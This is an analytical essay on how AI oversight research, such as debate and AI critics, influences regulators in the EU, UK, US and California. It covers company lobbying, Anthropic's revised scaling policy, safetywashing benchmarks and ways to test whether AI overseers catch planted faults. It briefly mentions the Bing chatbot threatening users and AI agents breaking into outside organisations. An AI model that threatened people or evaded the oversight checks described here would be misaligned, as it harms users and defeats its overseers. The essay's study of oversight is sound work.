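The Commerce Department renamed the American centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute, in June 2025. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign regulation. The announced tasks don't include scalable oversight. The centre tests companies' models under voluntary agreements and is part of NIST, whose standards are also voluntary. The centre's guidance could still have some legal effect in California, where SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards.

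The AI Act gives the EU's scientific panel a more direct role. Its members, up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to demand information or evaluate the model. An alert has to identify a dangerous model, so it could draw on an experiment showing that a particular company's oversight fails, but not on one showing that debate works. The panel also advises on methods for evaluating models, so it could recommend Elasky and colleagues' test as a state-of-the-art way to check whether an AI overseer works. That may be the most practical way for oversight research to influence any of these bodies.

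Only the Code's chairs combined technical knowledge with control over text that has legal consequences. Bengio, Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar led the group on technical mitigations. Privitera advised Bengio on the international report, and Rajkumar contributed to the first Singapore Consensus and had helped set up the British institute. They didn't need a go-between to explain the research, because they had helped write the summaries. Their power was temporary, and it was limited because the Commission ran the process and companies and civil society commented on every draft. The scientific panel will outlast the drafting groups, but its members don't write the text.

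### Are go-betweens the main channel?

There is a good case that safety institutes and scientific reports act as go-betweens for researchers and officials. Officials rarely have time to compare a dozen experiments, and citation studies suggest that AI research often reaches policy indirectly. An institute can do more than review the literature, because its staff can repeat a test or tell an official that an impressive result depends on an easy baseline. The strongest signs of oversight research in the EU Code and SB 53 also trace back to people who helped write or review these reports.

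If the same people write the reports and the rules, the reports may be a result of their influence rather than its cause. Bengio would probably have put guaranteed safety into the Code even if no international report had existed. The Californian case is better evidence that the reports themselves have influence, because legislators who hadn't written them used their categories.

Summaries also lose details that a rule-maker would need. The 2025 Consensus twice cites Engels and colleagues' work on measuring how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones, and describes such research as promising. It leaves out their estimate that oversight would usually fail in three of the four games they studied, even though three of the paper's four authors contributed to the Consensus and one of them, Max Tegmark, coordinated the writing. The Consensus also describes a safety case as a way for a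 developer to "convincingly demonstrate" safety, but one of the two papers it cites for this acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

These reports acknowledge doubt. In the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The Consensus records that some experts find loss of control implausible within several years while others consider it likely. But the reports omit details such as which judge a method works with, how much it costs and when it fails. An official who reads only that AI-assisted evaluation has limited reliability might reasonably drop the subject, even though Elasky and colleagues' critics sometimes helped.

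Summaries can't include information that companies withhold. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well their safeguards work. Institutes that depend on voluntary access can fill some of this gap, but a company that dislikes their findings can stop cooperating. The AI Office can legally require companies to provide information, so its questions matter more than the British institute's greater knowledge of debate.

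Elections can also redirect these bodies. The United States had a representative on the advisory panel for the first international report but isn't among the countries that nominated experts for the second, though China is. A change of name is weaker evidence of a new direction. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 but launched its alignment fund five months later. According to Transformer, the White House had called for similar research funding a week before that launch, so a government hostile to regulation may still pay for research on controlling AI.

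There is little evidence of how officials use the reports. Ministers praise them, but praise is weak evidence of use. The forewords to the 2026 report are a small clue to what two ministers, or their staff, took from it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls it an essential tool for policymakers and mentions no particular safeguard. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model crosses them, all of which companies were already using. Neither minister mentions safety cases or AI-assisted oversight.

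## Oversight research as reassurance to regulators

Ministers who never mention AI-assisted oversight are presumably not much reassured by it, but a result that officials misunderstand could leave the public worse off than one they never hear about. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make developers prove they can supervise their models before releasing them. A company presents an experiment in which debate helped a weak judge. Legislators conclude that researchers have the problem in hand and postpone the bill, even though the company doesn't use debate and nobody has tested it on the work its models do.

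To confirm that this had happened, we would need a submission or meeting record in which the company cited the method, a later change that weakened or delayed the rule, and an official who gave the method as a reason for the change. We would also need to know that the method was unproven or unused at the time, and to rule out simpler explanations such as lobbying over cost. Public letters can show that a company cited the method, but companies also talk to officials in private, so a letter that doesn't mention oversight research is only moderate evidence that nobody used the argument.

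### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety-washing can happen through ordinary test scores, without anybody lying. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They combined the results into a single capabilities score, using the weighting that best separated the models, which captured 70.8% of the variation between them. They then ranked the models on safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capability. This correlation ranges from −100%, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical.

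Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
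| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore report better "safety" scores by training a bigger model, without doing any work specifically on safety. How closely a score tracked capability also depended on the formula used. Two common ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy itself.

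Oversight researchers use GPQA and QuALITY in their experiments. Ren and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. They compared models that answered the questions unaided, whereas an oversight experiment uses such questions because somebody already knows the answers. Elasky and colleagues kept the models in each pairing fixed and measured what the critic added, so a more capable model can't explain their gains. Ren and colleagues anticipate this reply, warning that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened with tests of how well models cope with corrupted inputs.

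Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are outdated. In the policy debate, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the finding to show that standardised tests can be poor guides to real effects.

Ren and colleagues say that companies present capability gains as safety gains ("safety-washing") partly for public relations, especially under regulatory scrutiny. They say Google DeepMind misused a benchmark by reporting results on a set of bias questions as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison. They show that safety-washing is easy, but they don't identify an official whom such scores persuaded or show that the practice has changed a rule.

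### What companies told legislators

*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes the white paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had likewise argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk task, not on those that build general-purpose models. This argument doesn't depend on whether anybody can supervise the model.

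Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that the campaign succeeded, because the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave developers of powerful ones a shorter list of duties. The timing suggests that the lobbying had some effect, but three large companies wanted the same outcome, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to isolate.

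California's SB 1047 is a better test because several of the letters are public. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols, and an earlier version would have let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) mentioned its research into understanding and steering AI systems, but only to introduce itself. It argued against the bill on the grounds that AI safety was a "nascent field" in which researchers were still working out the best practices. It said the state might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and rigid rules could lock the industry into poor practices. Anthropic therefore wanted companies to publish safety plans whose content the state would neither prescribe nor enforce. A company would share liability if a poor plan contributed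 to a catastrophe.

Legislators then removed the proposed state agency and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic thus helped weaken a binding rule by arguing that safety science was immature, not by claiming that a new method had solved the problem.

A month later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It now said that the immaturity of the science was a reason for a law as well as against one, since a law could push companies to invest in improving the science. It also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

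OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive talent out of California. It said that companies' voluntary commitments to the White House had made AI more trustworthy. This is a form of reassurance, but it relies on promises about company practice, and OpenAI mentioned no oversight method. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

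Some politicians also argued that the science was immature. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren called AI safety science "still in its infancy" and the technical solutions behind the bill significantly underdeveloped. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He said that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science, and warned that the bill itself could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models.

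Companies had more success in shaping SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it and asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changes. The law requires companies to publish safety frameworks like those several had already adopted voluntarily. It also gives them 15 days to report most incidents, which Anthropic had requested in 2024 instead of 72 hours. The companies' existing policies may have reassured legislators that a light rule was enough, but there is no public evidence that an oversight experiment reassured them.

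### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Those policies proved easy to change. Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the second version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

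The revision also removed a promise to write something close to a safety case. Anthropic had committed that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks. It now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at a higher threshold, but doesn't commit to providing one itself.

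Anthropic (2026) did not claim that better oversight had made the pledge unnecessary. It said its evaluations couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" as well, in a statement to Business Insider.

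The pledge itself had reassured people. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy, but accepts that people could easily have thought it was binding. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly called it binding more than a dozen times. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitments broken.

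Williams and Freund took a more favourable view. They think it better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, although the goals aren't binding and the company grades its own progress. Still, an official who had relied on Anthropic to stop itself would have had to reconsider less than five months after SB 53 became law. The law may never have covered the pledge, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework.

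### The White House accord

Official reassurance was most explicit on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a signatory, wrote that the companies' commitments should give people more confidence in the technology.

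Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Under its main terms, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and report to a board committee. The accord doesn't name an oversight method. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, and the companies will develop standards among themselves. They could adopt Elasky and colleagues' test of AI overseers, or something much weaker.

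Companies' promises therefore reassured an official, and there is no sign that research played a part. It is less clear whether the accord displaced a binding rule. Anthropic had said in February that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, so a strict law was probably not close to passing. The accord also says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. A legislator citing the accord as a reason to vote against a specific bill would be better evidence of displacement.

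### Publishing a method creates obligations too

A company that reassures officials by describing its safety work also gives them a standard to hold it to. Several House Democrats implied that SB 1047 demanded the impossible. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that many leading companies had already agreed to similar testing and precautions in voluntary commitments to the White House. Anthropic had also told legislators that its own policy was a "reasonable burden" for companies able to train the largest models, which made it harder for a rival to call a similar requirement unreasonable.

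The best example of feasibility leading to wider adoption is Anthropic's use of classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic built them because its policy required stronger protection against chemical and biological misuse. It introduced them in May 2025 and later reported that they were feasible at reasonable cost. Some other companies added similar classifiers.

The revised policy also contains a commitment that could make demonstrations more useful. Williams and Freund report that if a competitor has implemented a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at comparable cost. A laboratory result wouldn't trigger this commitment, because the competitor must have put the safeguard into use. But a company that deployed a critic and published its cost could put pressure on Anthropic without any new law.

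Publishing failures carries a legal risk. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that publishes the failures of its own oversight is therefore probably doing more than managing its image. It could still benefit from regulation. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was useful evidence that the bill's duties were workable, but the company could already largely comply with the law it was asking for.

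Regulators sometimes need proof that a duty is feasible. A good demonstration could have addressed Lofgren's complaint about underdeveloped solutions, at least for the tasks it covered. It would not have addressed OpenAI's preference for federal rules or Lofgren's other objections, such as the bill's effect on openly released models.

### Demanding proof before any rule

Officials can also ask for too much evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that policies that would commit governments heavily should require strong evidence of the risks behind them. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood what risks AI poses beyond those of ordinary computer systems.

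There is a sound case for this caution, because a rule aimed at the wrong danger wastes effort and can discredit better rules. Anthropic similarly wrote in its August letter that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be people associating catastrophic risk with burdensome or illogical regulation.

Casper and colleagues respond that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory more than effects that spread slowly through society. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited such gaps in evidence by calling for more research whenever governments considered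 acting.

Casper and colleagues resolve this by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation. One is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. None of the seven jurisdictions surveyed had adopted this goal by February 2025.

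The comparison with tobacco needs care because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, people can ask for evidence in good faith. They also object that the article didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. That is a reason to examine the article's argument closely, but it doesn't refute the argument. The two sides may be closer in practice than they appear. Bommasani later helped lead the expert report that influenced SB 53, a law made up mostly of process rules.

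A duty to use debate would govern how a developer works, so it is process regulation by Casper and colleagues' definition, but it could cost far more than paperwork. An official could reasonably want a convincing demonstration that debate works before imposing it. A duty to report how often an AI overseer misses planted errors requires no such proof, and it would show whether a stricter rule was worth considering.

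The demand for demonstrated harm has been partly met. In 2024, Lofgren said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and nothing on that scale has happened since. But AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, so officials can now cite real incidents to justify rules about supervising AI agents.

### How to tell evidence from display

A company can publish a paper on debate about as easily whether or not it ever uses the method, so regulators can infer little about the company's conduct from publication alone. A company that has deployed a method can specify which models the method covers and how much of their work it checks. No developer is publicly known to have given these details for debate.

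Failure rates are more informative than descriptions, but Ren and colleagues' results show why they need a control. Suppose a company's reviewing model approved 30% of planted faults last year, and this year a newer model working with a critic approves 20%. If the newer model approves 21% without the critic, nearly all the gain came from a more capable reviewer. An official who saw only the first two figures could wrongly credit the critic with preventing a third of the errors. Officials should therefore ask for the failure rate with and without the method, on the same models.

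Outside replication matters because a developer can choose favourable tasks, and because similar studies of debate training have produced conflicting results. An audit doesn't necessarily replicate the developer's results. Under the White House accord, auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and a badly designed control can operate as intended while missing most errors. An audit could therefore produce what engineers call paper safety, meaning safety that is documented but not real. Auditors would learn more if they could insert their own errors and check whether the control catches them.

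A commitment is most convincing when a company with poor oversight would lose too much by making it. For example, a developer could promise to withdraw a coding agent if its reviewer approved more than 25% of the faults planted by an outside tester. That promise would force a company whose reviewer approves 40% to withdraw its product, but would carry very little risk for one whose reviewer approves 15%. Anthropic's pledge to pause seemed to be this kind of commitment, but it had an escape clause and the company could rewrite it. OpenAI did give up a release when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although it both set the standard and judged whether the model met it.
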